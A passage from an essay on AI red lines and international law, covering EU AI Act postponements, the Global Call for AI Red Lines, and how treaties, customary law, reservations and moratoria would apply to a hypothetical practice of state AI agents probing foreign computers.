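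The EU's delays are a better example of how existing investment affects the law. Its legislators postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs. They also gave generative AI providers four extra months to mark their output, to avoid "disrupting the market". Both decisions only delayed requirements, but they gave practices that the EU had already decided to regulate more time to grow.

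The American order restricted who could use two models but did not forbid any particular behaviour, so it was not a red line in the usual sense. Even so, it ended a service in other countries without their governments' involvement. In 1957 no state could have stopped a foreign satellite, but when a company runs AI on its own servers, its home government may be able to end the practice worldwide. That government would have much less control over a model that people had already downloaded.

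### Should governments draw the lines early?

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Its signatories included more than 200 former heads of state, diplomats, Nobel laureates and AI experts. They wanted clear, verifiable limits with "robust enforcement mechanisms", so that all developers of advanced AI would be held to the same thresholds. They proposed building on existing international rules and commitments companies had already made.

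Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers and director of the French Center for AI Safety, argued that the purpose was to prevent large and possibly irreversible harm before a major incident, according to HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). He said that governments that cannot agree on what they want from AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do".

Governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement by early December 2026. The EU's bans apply only in its own market, and the November conference on autonomous weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, requires each party to assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It lets the parties decide which uses, and it does not cover national defence.

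The case for acting early is strong where dependence on a practice is the main obstacle to removing it. A ban is easier before the practice spreads, because nobody has to withdraw a product or replace a weapon. Governments may also agree more easily before they know which of them will benefit most. But people seldom understand a technology's effects while it is still easy to control, a difficulty the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980.

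Early rules can miss the most important harm. The EU's legislators spent years on the AI Act, and their list of prohibited practices still left out nudification apps. An early red line can also forbid something useful. John Cobb Cooper's 1957 proposal, for example, would have put Sputnik's whole orbit under national sovereignty. One EU member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware, but the Commission thought other laws covered the risk well enough. A slightly broader ban, on any AI that can write attack code, would also have affected security teams that test their own networks.

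The EU has had to correct other early rules. The original act required providers and users of AI systems to ensure that their staff understood the technology. In 2026 legislators softened this to a duty to support staff in learning about it, partly because of the burden on smaller companies.

These mistakes are more a reason to keep early red lines narrow and easy to amend than a reason to wait. The EU could fix its list within two years because its legislature can decide by majority. States that made the same mistake in a treaty would have to negotiate an amendment, and governments that liked the old wording could refuse it. An international red line therefore needs more certainty about the harm than a national one.

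### What a later treaty can do

States can agree by treaty to give up almost anything that customary law allows them, and the treaty then takes priority over custom between the states that joined. The main exception is a small group of fundamental rules, such as the prohibition of genocide, that no treaty can override. But under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it.

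Suppose that from 2027 five governments openly use AI agents to probe computers in other countries for security flaws. The agents do not break in, and the five governments maintain that international law allows this. Most other governments say nothing. In 2037, sixty states adopt a treaty that bans such probing. The five governments abstain from the vote and never join the treaty.

None of the treaty's sixty parties could defend a new probe by pointing to ten years of tolerance. But if the five users carry out nine-tenths of all probes, the treaty could stop at most one-tenth, even if every party obeyed it.

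The legal position of the five states outside the treaty would depend on what the earlier silence meant. If it showed only that no rule prohibited probing, the sixty states could not accuse them of breaking the treaty. The sixty could still make probing a crime at home, block the traffic, prosecute operators within their reach and refuse to buy from companies that take part. If the silence had helped to create a customary right to probe, the five could argue that these measures interfered with it, though such a right would hardly require other countries to leave their computers open.

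A state that had been a persistent objector since 2027 would be in a better position. The other parties could not gain the same protection simply by signing the treaty in 2037.

The sixty states' ban seems unlikely to become customary law that binds everyone, at least at first. These states make up less than a third of the UN's 193 members. Under the North Sea test, the practice must also include specially affected states, and the main users would surely be among them.

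The users would still be wise to state that they did not accept the treaty. An abstention is not a clear objection, and if more states joined over the years, lawyers might begin to treat the users' silence as acceptance of the ban. When 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join and that their legal obligations would not change. No nuclear-armed state has joined since.

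A treaty without the main users may still make a practice embarrassing and close markets to companies that engage in it. But its parties may find it hard to keep to limits that a rival never accepted. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which Russia had never joined. In the hypothetical case, some of the sixty might likewise leave if they believed that probing gave the five users a serious advantage.

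The negotiators could avoid part of this problem by making the treaty take effect only after the main users had ratified it, but this would give each of those users a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has such a condition and has still not entered into force.

### Ways to keep the question open

A government that is unsure about an AI practice can publicly reserve its position. It might announce, for example, that it does not object to foreign governments' AI agents reading public websites, but does not accept that they may test the security of private systems. It could add that its present tolerance does not limit future rules. The statement is useful only if it names the practice, because other states would learn very little from a general reservation about all AI. The government should also repeat the statement when the practice changes significantly.

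A state can reserve its legal position with almost no effort, though it does not need to for most commercial AI, because companies' conduct does not create customary law. A reservation also does not reduce dependence, since a ministry can make one every year while the country's hospitals, banks and armed forces become unable to manage without the system.

A temporary ban addresses dependence directly by stopping the practice while governments study it. But the main users must cooperate, and they may resume whenever it suits them, as the Soviet Union and the United States did with nuclear tests in 1961. Compliance is also harder to check than it was for missile silos, which satellites could count, because the same data centre can run a permitted system or a forbidden one. A state that pauses voluntarily should say whether it thinks the law requires the pause. Otherwise, others may infer that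 the practice was lawful all along.

Expiry dates look more practical for national rules. If a permission ends on a fixed date, supporters of the practice have to argue for renewal, whereas under an open-ended exemption its opponents have to argue for a ban. The EU could have set a final date for all high-risk systems, as it did for those that public authorities use. A licence can work the same way if it states from the start that the government may withdraw or change it, so that customers know not to rely on it indefinitely.

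The AI Act also requires the Commission to review the prohibited list every year. Only the legislators can amend Article 5, but the review forces officials to look regularly at practices that nobody has formally approved. It works best if officials collect evidence about permitted uses between reviews. Otherwise each review may find that there is not enough evidence to extend the ban, as the first one did for emotion recognition at borders.

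A legislature can postpone a date it has set in law. The EU published its postponement of the high-risk rules on 24 July 2026, nine days before they were due to apply. Legislators would face the same pressure to delay an expiry date for a popular AI service, and probably more, because by then the service would have users as well as investors.
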